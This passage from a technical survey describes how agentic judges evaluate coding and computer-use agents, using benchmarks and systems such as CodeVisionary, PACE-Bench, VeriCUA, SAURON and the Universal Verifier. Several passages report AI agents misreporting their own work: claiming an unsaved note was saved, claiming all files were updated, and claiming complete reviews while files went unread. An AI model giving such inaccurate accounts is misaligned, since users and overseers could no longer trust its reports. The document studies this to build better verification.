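| Retrieve | extracts relevant parts of the trajectory | 90.2% |
| Planning | chooses the next actions | 88.5% |
| Memory | recalls earlier verdicts | 88.0% |

The first four modules account for the whole improvement. The researchers tried only one order, so the table can't show how much the locate module would help a judge that couldn't already read files.

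Search lowered agreement, so the researchers removed it before adding the retrieve module. They suspected that its keyword matching was too crude, but a method that compares meanings reached only 87.7% agreement. The projects were small enough for a model to read in full, so search added little and sometimes returned irrelevant code. It may be more useful in a large repository.

The retrieve module made no real difference on OpenHands but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.9% to 86.6%. Agreement fell to 82.5% when the researchers cut off the end of GPT-Pilot's trajectories, but did not fall when they cut off the beginning, because the last steps contain most of the information about the finished project.

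The best version left out search, planning and memory. Without a planning module, it is closer to a fixed sequence of checks than to an agentic judge in the strict sense. None of the eight modules runs the candidate's program, so the judge's only evidence of run-time behavior comes from saved files and trajectories.

The requirements depend on one another, so memory was supposed to save the judge from repeating checks, such as whether the data loads correctly. But the module stored verdicts, which can be wrong. Suppose the judge in the bicycle example accepts the first requirement because it has read only `clean.py`, and the next requirement is a chart of the same averages. If its memory already contains the verdict that the project leaves out cancelled rides, the judge has less reason to open `report.py` and may wrongly accept the chart too.

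Zhuge and colleagues think earlier acceptances made the judge accept later requirements too readily. They didn't trace individual errors, and the fall from 88.5% to 88.0% is about two requirements, so the experiment is better evidence that memory didn't help than that it did harm. A safer design would store what the judge observed, such as a command and its output, and have the judge decide each requirement afresh.

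### Combining several kinds of evidence

A judge that can also run programs and look at web pages will detect faults that are easy to miss in the code. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeVisionary*, describe a web page whose dropdown menu sends the value "Option1" to code that looks for "option1", so nothing happens when a user makes a choice. A text-only judge gave the page full marks. In another case, the task called for a feature from Python 3.14, and the text-only judge marked down a correct answer on the grounds that Python 3.14 didn't exist.

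CodeVisionary first sets up the software that the candidate's code needs, divides the task into requirements and writes a plan. It then works through the plan, choosing among several actions:

- running the program, or writing and running tests for it
- static analysis, which looks for errors in the code without running it
- taking a screenshot of a page, with or without clicking and typing first
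- searching the web for recent documentation
- reasoning about the code without a tool.

The judge writes a short report after each step and can change the plan as it goes. Three copies of the model then read the reports, score the code from 0 to 4 and discuss their scores for up to four rounds. The final score is the average.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 363 answers to difficult coding tasks in 23 programming languages. Two experts had scored each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. All the judges used GPT-4o.

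| Judge | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeVisionary | 0.301 |
| without screenshots and interaction | 0.268 |
| without web search and static analysis | 0.249 |
| without discussion between judges | 0.248 |
| without the set-up and planning procedure | 0.237 |
| without running programs and tests | 0.205 |
| Best text-only judge | 0.084 |

Running the code mattered most, even though the judge did so less than once per answer on average. Screenshots made less difference overall because few tasks had visual output. On tasks about user interfaces, CodeVisionary's rank correlation with the experts was 0.543, compared with 0.246 for the text-only judges.

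The overall correlation of 0.301 is still too low for a team to rely on such scores to rank individual answers. On an easier set of short Python snippets, a text-only judge had a slightly higher Pearson correlation than CodeVisionary (0.655 against 0.644), although CodeVisionary did better on two measures of ranking.

### Judging changes to a large repository

Most professional programming consists of changing existing software. A judge of this work has to assess a patch, which is a set of changes to the files in a repository, and the effect of a patch often depends on code it doesn't change.

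Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, examined how well a judge could predict whether two patches would pass and fail the same tests. The judge can open and search files, but it can't run the project's code or tests.

In one case, two patches to the web framework Django were meant to print the last two digits of a year. One of them called `format`, which is normally a built-in Python function. A judge with simple instructions treated the call as the built-in and rated the patches equivalent. A judge with stricter instructions searched for the definition and found that the same file defined another function called `format`, which expects a date, so the patch would crash.

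The stricter instructions are a template that requires the judge to write down what each patch changes and trace every test through the code before drawing a conclusion. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, and the judge took about 2.8 times as many steps.

In a second test, the judge compared 200 patches written by a coding agent with patches known to be correct. Half of the agent's patches worked.

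| What the judge had | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The patches and the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Access to the whole repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Access to the whole repository, and the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Repository access alone did not help the stronger model. It improved when the template required it to trace the code instead of guessing. Even then, the judge sometimes stopped tracing too early, guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or found a real difference and dismissed it. It had a correct patch and the test code to work from, which a judge of new work usually lacks.

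Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, describe a method that doesn't need a correct patch. An agent explores the repository and writes a rubric for the task, and a judge scores each candidate patch against the rubric without running tests. They used these scores to choose one of several patches for each real bug report in SWE-bench Verified. With patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B, the chosen patch fixed the bug 54.2% of the time, and the method beat the best alternative they tried by at least 3.5 points. When the agent didn't explore the repository first, its rubrics were too general.

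A judge can also test the reasoning behind a patch. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a judge that rebuilds the argument for a repair from the agent's trajectory. Each step of the argument must be based on the bug report, the code or an earlier step. The judge then checks whether the patch implements the repair that the argument supports.

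*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. Its benchmark, PACE-Bench, has 43 tasks from a large online retailer's internal development records. The median accepted solution changed 1,465 lines across 15 files. Experts reviewed 750 criteria for these tasks before any agent started work. Each criterion lists the conditions to meet and the alternatives to allow.

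The judging procedure has four stages. Software first rejects clear violations, such as a required interface value that is wrong. It then traces function calls to collect the changed code relevant to each criterion and the code that connects those changes to the rest of the program. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, assesses each condition, citing the collected code as evidence. Finally, fixed rules turn the model's findings into a verdict of covered, partial or missing.

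The table compares the procedure with reduced versions and with simpler judges. A severe error is a verdict of "covered" where the reference label is "missing", or the reverse.

| Judge | Agreement | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| with the whole patch instead of selected code | 87.7% | 1.5% |
| with a direct verdict instead of fixed rules | 76.3% | 5.9% |
| without the detailed criteria | 70.3% | 9.7% |
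| Judge that searches the repository freely, with the criteria | 78.0% | 1.5% |
| Plain judge with the criteria | 76.0% | 8.3% |
| Plain judge without them | 77.6% | 4.3% |

Unrestricted access to the repository raised agreement by only two points over a plain judge with the same criteria, but it removed most of the severe errors. A team that only wants to know whether a feature exists would therefore benefit more than one would expect from the agreement figures.

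The 95.2% is probably too high. Three annotators made the reference labels by reviewing existing verdicts and the evidence cited for them, and people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it. That bias would favour the full procedure over the other judges in the table. The procedure was still fairly consistent. When Liu and colleagues judged the same patches three times, the standard deviation of a task's score averaged 2.4 points, compared with 8.8 points when the agent repeated the task.

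### Using the finished application

A judge can play a game to find bugs that are hard to spot in its code, such as the player falling through the floor. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* tests this with a computer-use agent, a model that looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. The agent takes 30 actions in the application. The judge then receives the code, the list of actions, and a video or a series of screenshots.

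The first test used 6,858 pairs of web applications for which a user had picked a favourite. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time when it had only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the full interaction. The screenshot accounted for more than half of the gain. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, neither the screenshot nor the interaction made a measurable difference. An agent that clicked at random also brought some improvement, which suggests that many faults appear as soon as anyone uses the application.

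The researchers derived the second test's 412 requirements for games from users' complaints. An agentic judge that read only the code was 77.0% accurate, and interaction raised accuracy to 81.6%. But 323 of the requirements were broken, so on a plain count a judge that called all of them broken would have scored 78.4%, higher than the judge that read only the code. The judge's findings were more useful as feedback. A coding agent repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts when the feedback drew on interaction, and 55.4% when it came from the code alone.

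Some requirements are almost impossible to check without running the software. When professional annotators compared 160 pairs of web applications for *WebCoder* (2026), they disagreed mostly about interaction, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly or whether the application blocked an action that exceeded a limit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) used an interactive judge to select training examples for a Qwen model, and the model improved on both benchmarks the developers tried.

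A judge that clicks through an application can still fail to predict which of two designs people will prefer. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested plain judges and a workflow that planned its checks before carrying them out. None agreed with experts well enough to replace them, and ties were especially difficult to judge.

### Creating the situation to observe

An application responds to user input, so a judge can test any button by pressing it. But in a simulated world, the event a judge needs to see may never happen. For example, the judge can't assess how a character handles an insult if nobody insults that character.

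*Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, from June 2026, places the judge in a simulated household of five people. The judge plays one of the family and tests the others against 32 criteria, such as whether they keep promises or comfort someone in distress. It can look up relationships, memories and recent events, but it can change the simulated world only by talking and acting as any other character would. For each criterion, it plans a situation and decides in advance what would count as passing or failing, though it can also abstain.

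The researchers compared it with two judges that worked from a record of an ordinary session. One read the record once, and the other could search it and reread parts.

| | Reads the record | Searches the record | Takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria on which the judge reached a verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Human-labelled passes identified | 64% | 51% | 82% |
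| Human-labelled failures identified | 8% | 32% | 60% |

Agreement here counts every abstention as an error. Dividing agreement by the share of criteria decided gives a rough estimate of each judge's accuracy when it reached a verdict. This was 59% for the judge that read the record, 74% for the one that searched it and 76% for the one that took part. So the judge that took part was hardly better at interpreting evidence than the one that searched, but it had evidence far more often. On conflicts and broken promises, the judge that took part decided every case, while the other two decided about a fifth.

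All three judges did badly on criteria about memory. Even the judge that took part agreed with people only 33% of the time on these criteria. A judge assessing whether a character remembers something correctly has to find the original event in a long history.

A judge that takes part can give away the answer, for example by saying "You promised me a coffee this morning, remember?" when it is supposed to test whether the character remembers. The system rejects plans in which the judge hints at the desired behaviour or performs it itself. It also watches what the character does afterwards, because a leading question can easily get the character to agree but is less likely to get it to bring the coffee. The judge plans its encounters as it goes, so two characters may also face situations of different difficulty.

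### Where inspection goes wrong

The judge may read the wrong file. In the bicycle project, `old_report.py` might correctly leave out cancelled rides, but nothing uses it, so it doesn't affect the result. The judge can avoid this mistake by starting from the command the user will run and following the calls from there. Unconnected code is common in agents' work. On PACE-Bench, incomplete features and features the agent hadn't connected to the rest of the program together accounted for 72% of the marks lost.

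A judge may also accept a description of the code as proof that the code works. If the README contains the line "Cancelled rides are excluded", the judge should treat it as a claim to check. Function names can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested their procedure on patches that had the expected names in the expected places but no working code. These patches scored 4 out of 100 on average, and no criterion counted as covered, but the judge gave partial credit three times. Any team can run a similar test by adding false comments to a failed project and checking whether the verdict changes.

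A program may crash because the judge set up the sandbox incorrectly. Suppose `report.py` stops because the sandbox lacks a library. If the project lists that library as a dependency, the judge should have installed it; otherwise, the candidate may be at fault. When scoring a patch, the judge can also run the original software in the same sandbox. If that crashes too, the crash is not evidence against the patch.

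*SWE-PolyVision* (2026) describes a verifier that starts from a fresh copy of the environment each time and separately records patches it couldn't apply, patches that failed their tests, and runs invalidated by problems in the environment. A judge that tests a "delete account" button may leave the next check with no account to use, so the judge in *GUISpector* (2025) cleans up the application's environment before and after every run.

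Finally, the check may be more exact than the requirement, as with the word count that depended on whether headings were included. In the bicycle project, "the average length of a ride in each month" could be the mean or the median, and a ride that starts just before midnight on 31 January could count towards January or February. DevAI's experts had the same problem with dummy data and settled it only after marking the work. PACE-Bench's criteria settle such questions beforehand by listing alternatives, and an agent loses marks for choosing different names from those in the accepted solution only if the original request specified them.

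## Inspecting the state a computer-use agent leaves behind

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to create a note called "Boiler" on a phone, with the text "Engineer comes Tuesday at 9". The agent opens the notes app, enters the title, types the text and reports that it has saved the note. In this invented app, entering a title creates an empty file, and the app saves the text to that file only when someone taps the tick at the top of the screen, which the agent never did.

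False reports like this are common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of failures and found 679, or 10.3% of the total, in which an agent misreported its own actions. One agent left one of 15 files without a working update but reported that all 15 had one. Complaints can't show how often this happens, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured a similar failure on tasks that required agents to review files. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

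### What the log, the screen and the file can establish

| Record | What it contains | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | a claim that the note is saved | that the agent made the claim | whether the claim is true |
| Action log | typing, and no tap on the tick | what the agent tried to do | whether the app saved the text by itself |
| Final screen | the text in the app's editor | that the text reached the editor | whether it will survive when the app closes |
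| Stored file | a title and no text | that this file lacks the text | whether the app keeps the text somewhere else |

If an agent doesn't tap Save, the text it entered isn't necessarily lost, because many apps save automatically. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual controls, some tasks require only the right value in the live application, while others also require the agent to press a button such as Apply or Save.

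A screen can also look the same whether the result is right or wrong. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet that displays the same total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number. A judge that opens the file can see which one the cell contains. If the task is about how a chart or page looks, the screen is better evidence than the file.

A stored file doesn't show who wrote it. If the phone already had a "Boiler" note with the right text, the file would look correct even if the agent had done nothing. To rule this out, the judge needs a copy of the app's storage from before the run.

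### How VeriCUA checks the note

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a judge that combines these records under explicit rules. It starts once the agent has stopped. If it has access to the machine, it can take a new screenshot, read files and query databases, but it can't change anything. It would handle the note as follows:

1. It inspects the context. Before deciding what to check, the judge looks at which apps, folders and databases the phone has. Here it finds the folder of notes and a small index database that lists the title and length of each note.
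2. It writes requirements. The request leads to two: a note called "Boiler" exists, and its stored text is "Engineer comes Tuesday at 9". Both are "hard" requirements, which the run must meet to succeed. The judge can add "soft" ones, but they can't make up for a hard one that fails.
3. It chooses checks. For each hard requirement, it looks for two checks that use different sources. A check consists of one or more reads and a test of what they return. The test can be a line of Python or, for questions of meaning, a separate call to a model.
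4. It links each finding to a read. The harness runs the reads and records the tool, the arguments, the output and the kind of source. Every finding has to cite one of these reads, and the harness rejects a citation that matches none of them. The judge can therefore misinterpret a file, but it can't cite a file that it never opened.
5. It applies fixed rules to the findings, without another model call.

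The judge inspects the context first because a request to save a note doesn't specify where the app stores notes. A judge that guessed a folder might treat it as part of the task and fail a note the app had stored elsewhere. VeriCUA uses the folder only to find the note. Its instructions for writing requirements also exclude anything the user didn't ask for and treat quantities as exact. "Take one video" means exactly one new video, so on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the harness records the apps' storage before the agent begins.

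#### Observed evidence and the agent's claims

Sun and colleagues divide evidence into attested and asserted. Attested evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed. It includes the agent's final message, its reasoning and a screenshot taken before the action whose effect is in question. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it cannot by itself show that a run met a requirement.

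The harness also marks each source as persistent or volatile. Files and databases are persistent, while a screenshot of the current screen is volatile. With access to the machine, the rules for a requirement $r$ are

$$\text{status}(r) = \begin{cases} \text{met} & \text{if one persistent, attested read confirms it} \\ \text{unmet} & \text{if two separate reads refute it} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if the evidence settles neither} \end{cases}$$

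The run succeeds if all hard requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, the judge abstains.

| Requirement | Read | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note called "Boiler" exists | list the notes folder | a file with that title | met |
| It contains the requested text | open the file | no text | unmet |
| | query the index | a length of 0 | |

The verdict is that the run failed. A new screenshot would still show the text in the editor, but a screenshot is a volatile source and can't confirm that the app stored the text. If the app had no index and the judge found no other way to test the second requirement, there would be only one refutation. Whether the requirement was met would then be unknown, and the judge would abstain.

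VeriCUA treats a file search that finds nothing as weak evidence, because the search may have been in the wrong place, as with web searches. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence to refute a requirement than to confirm it.

In one case, a user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store. In another case, the simpler judges rejected a successful run, but VeriCUA found the requested items in the right order in the app's playback database.

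Sun and colleagues describe a judge that chooses each check based on what it has already found. But in their set-up for live machines, the model inspects the context and then writes its checks in two parallel calls, which makes it closer to a judge that plans first than to a fully agentic one.

### Results on live machines

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld, on desktop tasks from OSWorld, and on scientific software from ScienceBoard. Each benchmark's own checking program supplied the reference labels. They compared VeriCUA with two simpler methods, a single-pass judge and a generated script. The single-pass judge reads the instruction and the final screenshot. The generated script is a program that a model writes for each task and runs once, with full access to the device. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash. The table counts VeriCUA's abstentions as failures.

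| Test | Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Single-pass judge | 78.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| | Generated script | 82.4% | 84.8% | 16.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | Single-pass judge | 73.4% | 75.0% | 27.9% |
| | Generated script | 75.9% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Single-pass judge | 71.6% | 60.0% | 24.8% |
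| | Generated script | 76.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% |
| | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

The AndroidWorld results come from few runs. The published percentages are consistent with 74 runs, of which 41 failed. The single-pass judge accepted six of the failed runs, the script accepted eight, and VeriCUA accepted three. Those counts give false-positive rates of 14.6%, 19.5% and 7.3%, which differ slightly from the published rates, but VeriCUA's rate is still well below the other two.

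The single-pass judge is a weak baseline because a final screenshot often lacks the fact needed to judge the run. The script is a stronger baseline because it could read the same files as VeriCUA. On ScienceBoard, it still accepted 28 of 129 failed runs, compared with seven for VeriCUA. Sun and colleagues attribute this to scripts that checked the wrong places because the model wrote them without first inspecting the software. The script also had no copy of the earlier state and couldn't abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inspecting the software first.

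Most ScienceBoard runs failed, so a judge that rejected every run would have been right 76.3% of the time. The single-pass judge was less accurate than that, and the script was barely more accurate.

On OSWorld, VeriCUA halved the false positives but recognised slightly fewer successes than either rival. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of its 28 false positives were successful runs that the official checker had wrongly marked as failures. They give no such estimate for the other judges, whose false positives may also include mislabelled runs.

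The clearest evidence that reading stored state helps comes from comparing VeriCUA with a version that could only look at the interface. On AndroidWorld, the interface-only version reached a verdict on 45% of runs and recognised 57.6% of the successes. With access to files and databases, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 82% and recognised 87.9%. Each version accepted three failed runs as successes. The strict rules already kept false positives low, and the extra reads let the judge confirm successes it would otherwise have left undecided.

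### What abstaining does to the numbers

On the 82% of AndroidWorld runs that VeriCUA decided, it was right 95.1% of the time. The 90.5% in the table is lower because it treats every abstention as a verdict of failure, which is sometimes wrong. If a judge decides a share $d$ of the runs with accuracy $a$, and a share $f$ of the undecided runs truly failed, its overall accuracy is

$$A = d \cdot a + (1 - d) \cdot f$$

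Solving for $f$ shows how often "failure" was the right label for an undecided run. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so the OSWorld counts may be off by one.

| Test | Runs decided | Decided correctly | Runs undecided | Undecided runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61 of 74 | 58 (95.1%) | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| OSWorld | 282 of 361 | 250 (88.7%) | 79 | 37 (47%) |
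| ScienceBoard | 119 of 169 | 109 (91.6%) | 50 | 37 (74%) |

When VeriCUA abstained on an OSWorld run, counting that run as a failure was no more accurate than chance. Counting abstentions as failures also accounts for nearly all the successful runs VeriCUA missed, about 42 of 46 on OSWorld and all four on AndroidWorld.

A team selecting successful runs as training data can discard the undecided ones and lose only some good examples. Undecided runs are harder to handle when measuring an agent. If they count as failures, VeriCUA would give a success rate of 39% on OSWorld, compared with 44% from the official checker and about 49% from the two simpler judges. Leaving them out could also bias the result, because they may be unusually difficult. The team can avoid both problems by reporting them separately or having a person check them.

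VeriCUA can also judge a run several times. It keeps a verdict even if only some passes reached it, and abstains if two passes reach opposite verdicts. Sun and colleagues combined three ordinary passes with one that could also look at images, on a set of AndroidWorld runs chosen partly because earlier passes had disagreed or abstained. The combined passes decided 87% of the runs and agreed with the labels on 87%, counting abstentions as failures. Adding the visual pass helped more than repeating the ordinary one.

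#### Treating unresolved requirements as unmet

Other judges don't abstain. SAURON, described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget before reaching a decision.

SAURON splits the work between an investigator and a checker. In one example, a user asks for an updated report on February's spending, and one requirement is that the Amazon total matches the account data. The investigator claims that the report gives $1,147 and that the agent's earlier lookup returned $1,832.48, and it names the source of each figure. The checker fetches both sources. Software compares exact values, and a model assesses anything that needs interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. SAURON accepts a verdict only if claims that passed this check support it, and in this example they support "unmet".

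Some of its requirements concern how the agent does the task, such as checking a particular bank account before reporting a total. The judge can't confirm this from the saved report, so it has to read the log. VeriCUA's instructions cover only the result, not the method.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 requirements from 100 runs by a personal assistant. People had marked about 30% of the requirements as unmet. SAURON's F1 for finding those was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next-best judge, Gandalf, which could inspect the final state but not the log. The gap was wider on requirements about conduct, where SAURON scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. In a separate test with planted faults, SAURON caught 97% of them and raised a false alarm on 2% of clean runs.

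Marking unresolved requirements as unmet suits this measure because it can only increase the share of unmet requirements that the judge finds. It also produces more false alarms, though these stayed rare here. Where evidence is harder to reach, as on OSWorld, the same rule could reject many successful runs.

### When only a recording remains

Often nobody has kept the machine, and the judge has only a recording made up of screenshots and the action log. In the note example, the last screenshot shows the text in the editor, but nothing in the recording shows the file. In such cases, VeriCUA searches the recording up to three times, first for support and then for refutations. It marks a requirement as met only if every search it completes finds attested support.

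If the task stays unresolved, the version that Sun and colleagues tested falls back on the model's initial verdict rather than abstaining. The model gave that verdict before the search, based on the last five screenshots and the log. The fallback was used on 23% of the recordings from WebArena, a set of web tasks. A model that sees the text in the editor may well accept the unsaved note.

VeriCUA was more accurate than three other judges on all the recorded tests. It beat the best of the three by 1.4 points on WebArena, 3.1 on AndroidWorld and 2.9 on OSWorld. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labeled recordings, it scored 87.2% against 83.7%, and on the 284 hardest it scored 70.4% against 65.7%.

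A fourth comparison, in the paper's appendix, is less favorable to VeriCUA. OSReward's own single-call judge, running on the same model, scored 87.0% on the full set, almost the same as VeriCUA, and had higher balanced accuracy (88.2% to 86.3%). On the hard recordings it scored only 57.0%. These scores imply that on the other 735 recordings the single-call judge was right about 99% of the time and VeriCUA about 94%. VeriCUA's longer search improved accuracy on hard cases but introduced errors on easy ones. Search and code tools similarly introduced errors in pairwise judging when the text-only judge was already nearly perfect.

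A stronger model also closed most of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, in a single call, scored 69.7% on the hard recordings and 89.7% overall. A team that has only recordings should therefore try a better model before building a more elaborate search, especially since one VeriCUA pass costs roughly ten times as much as a single call.

### The Universal Verifier: better rubrics without new evidence

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, from April 2026, judges agents on web tasks without opening any files (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). It receives the task, the recorded screenshots, the action log and the agent's final answer. It examines the recording closely but doesn't revisit the website or query anything, so it gathers no new evidence. Its false-positive rate is near zero on some tests.

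A model first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done. The judge then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and reads the most relevant ones closely, so that it doesn't lose evidence from the middle of a long run. It scores the run against the rubric twice, once from the log alone and again with the screenshots. If the scores differ, the agent may have made something up. A further pass checks for side effects, such as an item in the shopping cart that the user never asked for.

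The judge gives two results. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

$A$ is the set of criteria that apply to the run. In one task, the user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi, if there is one. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that there were direct flights and 1 of 4 for the price, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would not have applied, and full marks on the other two would have given the agent 9/9. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can also get full marks for process and fail on outcome.

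Much of the development work went into the rubric. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an early version also gave points for ticket prices and links, which the user hadn't requested. The agent failed with 5/9, but passed with 5/6 once those criteria were removed. Another fix stops the rubric from deducting points twice for one mistake. In a task about the net worth of the pop singer with the longest surname, an agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. Rosset and colleagues credit the rubric with about half of the improvement in agreement with people during development.

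#### How low the false-positive rate really is

To test the judge, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 web runs. In-house experts labelled the process and outcome of 140 runs, and outside annotators did the same for the other 106. The table gives results for outcomes.

| Judge | False positives, 140 runs | Successes missed, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | Successes missed, 106 runs |
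|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues are only partly right to attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than its model. On the first set, switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 removed most of its false positives but made it miss many more successes. The Universal Verifier had fewer false positives than either rival running on the same model. It also missed fewer successes than they did on the first set, but more on the second.

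The 8% is a better guide than the 1%, because the developers used the 140 runs to refine the judge. The labels for the 106 runs have a different problem, which is that annotators first judged each run alone but could change their labels after seeing the judge's verdict and reasons. They changed about one outcome label in six, nearly always from success to failure, and the table uses the revised labels. The judge missed 62% of successes by the original labels and about a third by the revised ones. Its false-positive rate hardly changed.

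Some of those changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the user asked for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, and the agent set all the filters correctly. An annotator accepted the result until the judge's output showed that there was a cheaper car in the same list. But people may also accept a confident, detailed explanation even when it is wrong, so the true rate of missed successes probably lies between the two figures.

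The annotators saw the same screenshots as the judge, so neither set of labels can reveal an error that the recording doesn't show. If the annotators and the judge both accepted the unsaved note, the benchmark would count that as agreement. A near-zero false-positive rate here means that the judge rarely accepts a run when people can see that it failed. That is a weaker result than the one from VeriCUA's comparison with programs that check the final state.

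No experiment has compared the Universal Verifier and VeriCUA on the same runs, but their results are consistent. Strict rules about evidence, whether in a rubric or in VeriCUA's statuses, keep a judge from accepting failed runs. But a strict judge with only screenshots also misses many successes. The Universal Verifier missed about a third, and the version of VeriCUA that couldn't read files missed 42%. Access to stored state let VeriCUA recover most of those successes without accepting more failures. A team that has only screenshots will probably gain most from a better rubric. A team that can also inspect the machine's stored state should use both.

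### When the saved value is wrong

A judge can read a file without knowing what it should contain. The final check in StateAct, an agent built by Yang and colleagues, illustrates this. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate model call receives the original instruction and read access to the machine. It doesn't see the agent's messages or plan, so a persuasive account can't sway it. The agent must fix any fault this call finds.

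In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the downloads folder had all 14, but the calendar had stored only eight, and the check caught this. The check was good at detecting missing files, unsaved work and results in the wrong place, but much worse at detecting wrong contents. Of the 76 tasks that reached the check and ended with an imperfect result, it had passed 68. In most of those 68, a value was wrong and the check couldn't independently determine the right one.

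That figure understates how well the check works, because the 76 wouldn't include a task that the check rejected and the agent then fixed completely. Even so, the check missed most of the remaining errors despite having direct access to the saved state. The note "Engineer comes Tuesday at 9" is easy to verify because the user supplied the words. If the user had asked the agent to find the appointment in an email and put it in a note, the judge would also have to find the right email.

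### Environments built for checking

A developer who builds the environment can decide the right answer in advance. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fara-1.5* to collect training data for a family of web agents. They built six working websites, including an email service and a calendar, and controlled the database behind each one.

For tasks that change data, software copies the database before and after the run and lists every row that differs. A model then decides whether the differences are exactly the ones the user asked for. If the task is to move a meeting from two o'clock to three, the list should contain one changed meeting. If it also contains a deleted invitation, the run fails, even though nobody thought to check the invitations. A judge that chooses where to look could easily miss that deletion. For tasks that only ask a question, the developers store the answer,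 or a database query that produces it, before the agent starts.

Awadallah and colleagues can't read the databases of live websites, so there they use the Universal Verifier and keep runs with a process score of at least 0.8. Several of them also built that judge, but they still prefer the database comparison wherever a task allows it. They report that the comparison gives less noisy labels but publish no figure. They can't use it for most of their training examples, since 60% came from runs on the web. Runs on the built websites made up 12.8%.

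*OpenComputer* uses a similar approach for 33 desktop applications, with a fixed program for each that reads its files, databases and settings. Such a program can look for an application's data in the wrong place. In one task, an agent correctly tagged three photographs in the photo editor darktable. The checking program looked for the tags in a database that no longer contained them, got an error, and counted all four tag requirements as failed. Under rules like VeriCUA's, a requirement should be marked unknown when the query fails.

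The developers found such faults by running an agent on 450 simple tasks and comparing the program's verdicts with those of a language-model judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of these faults. On the 120 tasks that people had graded, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with the human verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs led the language-model judge by only six points. Comparing verdicts would have missed any mistake that the program and the judge both made.

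Before it checks a task, the *OpenComputer* software also tries to save the agent's work in applications where saving matters. This prevents an otherwise correct result from failing because the agent forgot to save, but the software could also save the "Boiler" note for an agent that hadn't saved it and give that agent full marks. A developer who wants to know whether agents save their work has to check the files before doing anything else to the application.

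The benchmark also leaves out 17 generated tasks because a program couldn't reliably check every requirement. For example, a diagram's file may list an arrow and two boxes without specifying whether the arrow joins them, so the judge has to look at the picture.

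## Testing whether tools make the judge more accurate

Teams that give a judge tools often also rewrite its prompt, move it to a different harness or switch to a newer model. If accuracy then rises, any of these changes could be the reason. In Findeis and colleagues' test on long factual answers, for example, most of the gain that had seemed to come from tools came from a fuller prompt.

### A controlled comparison

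The test below changes only the judge's access to tools.

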